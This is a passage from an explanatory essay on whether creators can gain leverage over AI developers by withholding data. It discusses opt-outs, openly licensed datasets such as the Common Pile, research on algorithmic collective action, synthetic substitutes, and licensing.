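| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4% | 58.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 72.5% |

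The small Apertus model is competitive on both language understanding and factual knowledge. The large one matches Llama on language understanding but scores almost eight points lower on factual knowledge. Apertus's factual knowledge score rose only two points from the small model to the large one, compared with 13.5 points for Llama.

We would expect that pattern if larger models lose more when text is missing. But it could easily have other causes, because Apertus differs from Llama in much more than its treatment of opt-outs. About 40% of its training text is not in English, and it was trained with a method that discourages memorizing passages. The team also suspects that it trained the large model with too low a learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights. Measuring the effect of the opt-outs would require training a second 70-billion-weight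 model the same way on the unfiltered text. Apertus does show that a public project can honor opt-outs retroactively and still produce a competitive small model.

### Training only on openly licensed text

Opt-outs remove only the sites that object. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter rule by using only text in the public domain or under a license that lets anyone use it for any purpose. They gathered eight terabytes from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, code and Stack Exchange. They left out sources, such as one collection of YouTube transcripts, when they weren't confident that the real owner had granted the license.

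The Common Pile researchers first compared datasets by training a model with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on two tests of academic knowledge and much worse on several tests of everyday common sense.

Next they trained two models called Comma, each with seven billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The first beat earlier models of the same size and with the same amount of training, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at code. The second was competitive with Llama 2. Both lagged on some questions about everyday situations, probably because openly licensed text contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. Bloggers and hobbyists therefore supply writing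 that scholars and governments don't, but they are among the hardest people to organize.

The supply of open text is also limited. To reach two trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma on the same mixture twice, which meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. In mid-2025, Comma matched models from 2023, which suggests that a developer limited to open text could build a useful model but would struggle to keep up.

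Even this dataset doesn't consist only of willing contributions. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose an open license didn't necessarily have AI training in mind.

### How many people does it take?

Organizers' odds seem much better in research on algorithmic collective action. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members coordinate changes to their own data to steer a company's model. It defines the critical mass as the smallest share of the population that can reach a chosen level of success.

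In one version, the group wants a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to associate a rare signal with a category the group chooses. For an ideal classifier, the critical mass is at most ξ / (1 − S + ξ), where S is the success rate the group wants and ξ is the share of ordinary data that contains the signal by chance. If the signal occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data and the group wants to succeed 90% of the time, about 1% of people are enough. If the signal is ten times rarer, about 0.1% are enough.

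Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers, using a small language model that labels each résumé with skills. When participants could change both the text and the labels, they succeeded with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés in their target category, which was 1% to 5% of the total, and even then they could not reliably control which label the model ranked first.

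We can't use these numbers to estimate how many writers would have to strike against a chatbot. The freelancers added unusual data to teach the model one narrow association, whereas strikers remove ordinary data in the hope of making the model worse overall. Under the power law above, a strike by 0.5% of average contributors would raise the reducible error by 0.05%.

Other assumptions also fit language models poorly. Each freelancer supplied one résumé, but on the web one publisher may supply millions of pages and most people supply almost nothing. The experiment's model learned from whatever the participants submitted, whereas developers of large language models filter web text, remove duplicates and then train the model further on examples they choose. Any of these steps could weaken a group's influence.

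Later research relaxes the assumption of one perfectly coordinated group. *Sync or Sink* (2025) allows for noise and several groups, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) also covers groups acting at once. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers companies that train models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. This limit protects individuals but presumably also makes it harder for them to influence the model together.

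Organizers also have to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues adapt a classic economic model in which each member gives up an amount c and receives a benefit S, which grows with the size of the group. Outsiders give up nothing and still receive a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S is greater than c / (1 − γ). Suppose full success is worth 1 and each member gives up 0.1. If outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once the group's success is worth more than 0.2. If outsiders get 95%, it would have to be worth more than 2, which is impossible.

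Many demands that creators make of AI companies would, if met, also benefit creators who did nothing to support them. If a strike persuaded a company to stop training on photographs, for example, photographers who hadn't joined it would benefit too. A group could avoid this by negotiating payments for its members only. Making it easier to join also helps, and the default opt-outs that Lawenda counted require nothing of website owners. But an owner who has never noticed the setting hasn't committed to a strike, and may switch it off as soon as someone offers a small payment.

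Some people would join out of conviction, without making this calculation. In a survey cited by Vincent and colleagues, half of respondents were interested in stopping or changing their use of a company's technology as a protest, and 30% said they already did so.

### Substitutes for withheld data

A strike also fails if the company can get equally good data elsewhere. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) warns that developers could replace some human data with model-generated text. It cites one experiment in which feedback from a model made a chatbot more helpful and less harmful than human feedback alone had. In another, synthetic text provided a significant part of the benefit of human text in the first stage of training.

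Synthetic data can replace some kinds of data better than others. A model can write thousands of new math exercises, but it can't report what a town council decided last night unless someone who was there has published it.

Withheld text can also influence models through synthetic data, even when their developers respect opt-outs. The Apertus team used some synthetic examples to teach its model to follow instructions, and used a Qwen model to score answers on controversial topics. Kandpal and colleagues avoided text generated by language models because it isn't clear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

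Companies can also buy licenses. A license may be the concession a publisher wanted, but it weakens everyone still withholding data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that publishers have licensed creators' work to AI companies without the creators' consent. A forum may also sell the posts of someone who has opted out on their own blog.

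Finally, a company with a popular chatbot can learn from its users' questions and corrections, if its terms and the law allow it. Writers and photographers can't withhold this data unless they are users themselves. A strike by users would most closely resemble the strikes Vincent and colleagues had in mind, but many people would have to give up a tool they find useful or turn off data sharing.

Chan and colleagues propose a national data trust to give the public more bargaining power. A public body would collect text from the internet and feedback from paid workers, license them to commercial developers for a share of revenue, and check that the developers used no other data. The money could support artists and other contributors. The trust would give the public much more power than scattered strikes, but it would need strong political support. It would do little for someone who objects to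 AI training altogether, since the trust would do the scraping itself.

### Fresh, specialist and live data

Wührl and colleagues distinguish between data that shapes a model during training and data the model receives while answering a question. Creators have more leverage with the second kind. A model that finished training in spring has no data on who won an election in autumn, so the chatbot has to look it up. If a publisher blocks this lookup, the effect is immediate, whereas withholding training data matters only when the company trains its next model. Fastcase used this leverage when it stopped sending Alexi daily updates during their contract dispute.

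The publisher still needs to be hard to replace. If one newspaper blocks a chatbot, the chatbot can usually find the election result in another. A company that runs the only complete database of shipping movements or drug prices is in a stronger position because the chatbot can't get the full data elsewhere. Fan and colleagues' results for training fit this pattern, since removing news had almost no effect and restoring medical pages had some effect.

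AI companies could also lose fresh data without anyone organizing a strike. Wührl and colleagues point to reports that fewer people visit the original sources when a chatbot answers their questions, even if it links to them. They warn that creators who get neither readers nor money will contribute less. This decline might eventually hurt AI companies more than a deliberate strike would, but it gives creators no leverage, because people who have stopped writing aren't demanding anything a company could agree to.

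Large publishers and platforms can negotiate data-access agreements on their own and have lawyers to enforce them. Wührl and colleagues support collective bargaining for individual creators, who otherwise depend on these intermediaries to pass the money on.

### Who loses when only some developers comply?

Respecting creators' wishes means more work for developers as well as less data. *The Common Pile v0.1*, an announcement by EleutherAI, the nonprofit that led the project, describes two years of curation with partners at universities, companies and a national laboratory. The team checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and selected more than 2,000 YouTube channels. A rich company can instead pay for licenses or buy and scan books, while a company that ignores opt-outs avoids these expenses.

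Opt-outs can therefore hurt the developers who treat creators best. If medical publishers opt out, a university that complies may end up with a model that gives worse medical answers, while a competitor that ignores the opt-outs is unaffected. The university is also easier to criticize for mistakes, because it publishes its data and methods. Creators who want to constrain the largest companies may end up making the models of nonprofit rivals less useful.

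One response is to exempt nonprofits, but Wührl and colleagues describe companies reusing data that nonprofits collected, sometimes under legal exceptions meant for research. Vincent and colleagues see a similar problem with Wikipedia and other shared resources. Anyone may use them, but the companies with the most computing power gain the most from every improvement.

Creators could instead give their work directly to a developer they trust. Vincent and colleagues estimate that a fairly small group could make a large difference to such a developer. In the illustration above, a model with a fifth of the data would have only 17% more reducible error than one with all of it. But EleutherAI and the Apertus team believe in publishing their training data, or the means to recreate it, so that others can inspect it. A nonprofit that published donated work would make it available to the companies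 its donors wanted to keep it from, but keeping the work private would sacrifice much of the openness that made the nonprofit worth supporting.
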